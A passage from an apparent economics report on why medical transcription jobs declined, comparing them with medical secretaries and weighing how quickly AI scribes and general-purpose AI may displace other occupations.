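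Scores for whole occupations also hide differences in how people are employed. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, scored the tasks of online freelancers, including transcribers. The model predicts large changes in how they work but smaller threats to their income, partly because AI also saves them time on the unpaid parts of freelancing. In a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and 20 follow-up interviews, workers reported growing competition. The sample is small, but American transcriptionists had a similar experience. Those paid by the line to type at home had much less protection than those paid by the hour in a hospital.

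### The same score, the opposite result

Medical secretaries are a good comparison because they have the same score as transcriptionists in the ILO mapping and work in the same hospitals and clinics. They are also one of 18 occupations that BLS has flagged as exposed to AI. Together, the 18 had about 10 million jobs and shrank by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The other 17 shrank by 1.6%, the Daily Herald reports. Those figures imply that medical secretaries gained more than 100,000 jobs in a year.

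Medical secretaries type and file, as transcriptionists do, but they also answer the phone, book appointments and deal with patients. Doctors can't easily do that work while seeing patients, and there is more of it as health care grows. BLS was wrong to assume that more care would mean more transcription jobs, but the same assumption seems to hold for medical secretaries.

One year of this survey is weak evidence, since the count of transcriptionists once rose 13% in a year for no real reason. Some employers may also have started using the secretary title for people they previously listed under another title. AI systems that answer phones and book appointments could change the result within a few years. Still, the comparison fits the research on how employment outcomes vary among occupations with similar exposure, described in the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI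 and future of work research* (2026).

### What made transcription easy to cut

Four features of transcription made it unusually easy for hospitals to stop paying for it. One was that both the recording and the report were digital, so a typist in Bangalore or software could take over without the hospital changing anything else.

Transcription was also priced by the line, so a manager could compare that price with an offer from India or a software company and cut the cost without dismissing anyone. Few salaried office jobs have a price for each task, which makes it harder to see what a tool would save.

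No law required a transcriptionist to do the work, and certification was voluntary, so a hospital could hand it to anyone. Machovec and colleagues expect lawyers' jobs to grow 5.2% between 2023 and 2033, partly because lawyers will have to review what AI writes. They expect paralegals' jobs to grow only 1.2%.

The fourth and probably most important feature is that the customer could take the work back. The doctor already knew what the note should contain, had to sign it anyway and rarely got paid for the extra minutes. By contrast, a company that buys translations can run a contract through a machine translator, but it can't check the result if nobody there reads Portuguese.

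Jobs without all of these features can shrink quickly too. Customer service representatives mostly earn an hourly wage, not a piece rate, and their number fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. Transcription shrank at about the same rate, 4.9% a year, in its worst long stretch. The figures don't show how much of the decline in customer service jobs was due to AI.

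People study transcription because it declined, so a forecaster who collects only such cases will expect too much decline elsewhere. The case is good evidence of how a forecast can fail, but little evidence of how often that happens. BLS was wrong about the direction for about one occupation in five, including transcription.

### Will general-purpose AI skip the slow stages?

Transcription took more than two decades to lose 58% of its jobs. Some argue that AI will cause similar losses in other occupations much faster. Latif summarises the view that AI differs from earlier technology because it can handle nonroutine mental work, so the labour market may not correct itself as it did before.

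The history of transcription gives this argument some support. Each stage needed its own technology. Offshoring needed cheap data links, back-end speech recognition needed about 50 typed reports from each doctor, and front-end speech recognition needed an EHR to dictate into. A general-purpose model needs no training on each doctor's voice, and an improved version can reach every customer as a software update. It can also do several tasks at once, so it may take over typing, checking and filing together. The fastest change in this history happened at the University of Wisconsin's health system, where most clinicians with remote human scribes gave them up as the AI scribe arrived.

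Machovec and colleagues at BLS, by contrast, write that displacement "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect", because employers need time to work out how to use a new tool. Transcription also supports this view. Continuous speech recognition was on sale in 1997, but the steepest job losses came after 2011. Hospitals needed EHRs, which most of them bought only once the government paid for them, and they were waiting for doctors to accept the typing rather than for accurate software.

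AI scribes have spread somewhat faster than earlier speech software did. The share of American healthcare providers using speech recognition rose from 22% to 47% between 2009 and 2013, or about 6 points a year. Access to AI scribes at five academic health systems rose from zero to 21% of clinicians in just over two years, or about 10 points a year. Those systems are not typical, and clinicians with access may not use the scribes regularly.

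The disagreement is about what causes the delay. Better AI will shorten future delays if past ones came mostly from the limits of the technology, but it will help less if they came from budgets, contracts and habits. In either case, EHRs and fast networks are now in place. Wisconsin could move quickly because it already bought transcription from outside as a separate service with its own bill, which it could cancel as soon as the software was good enough. A hospital that wanted to automate part of a medical secretary's job would first have to work out who would do the rest.
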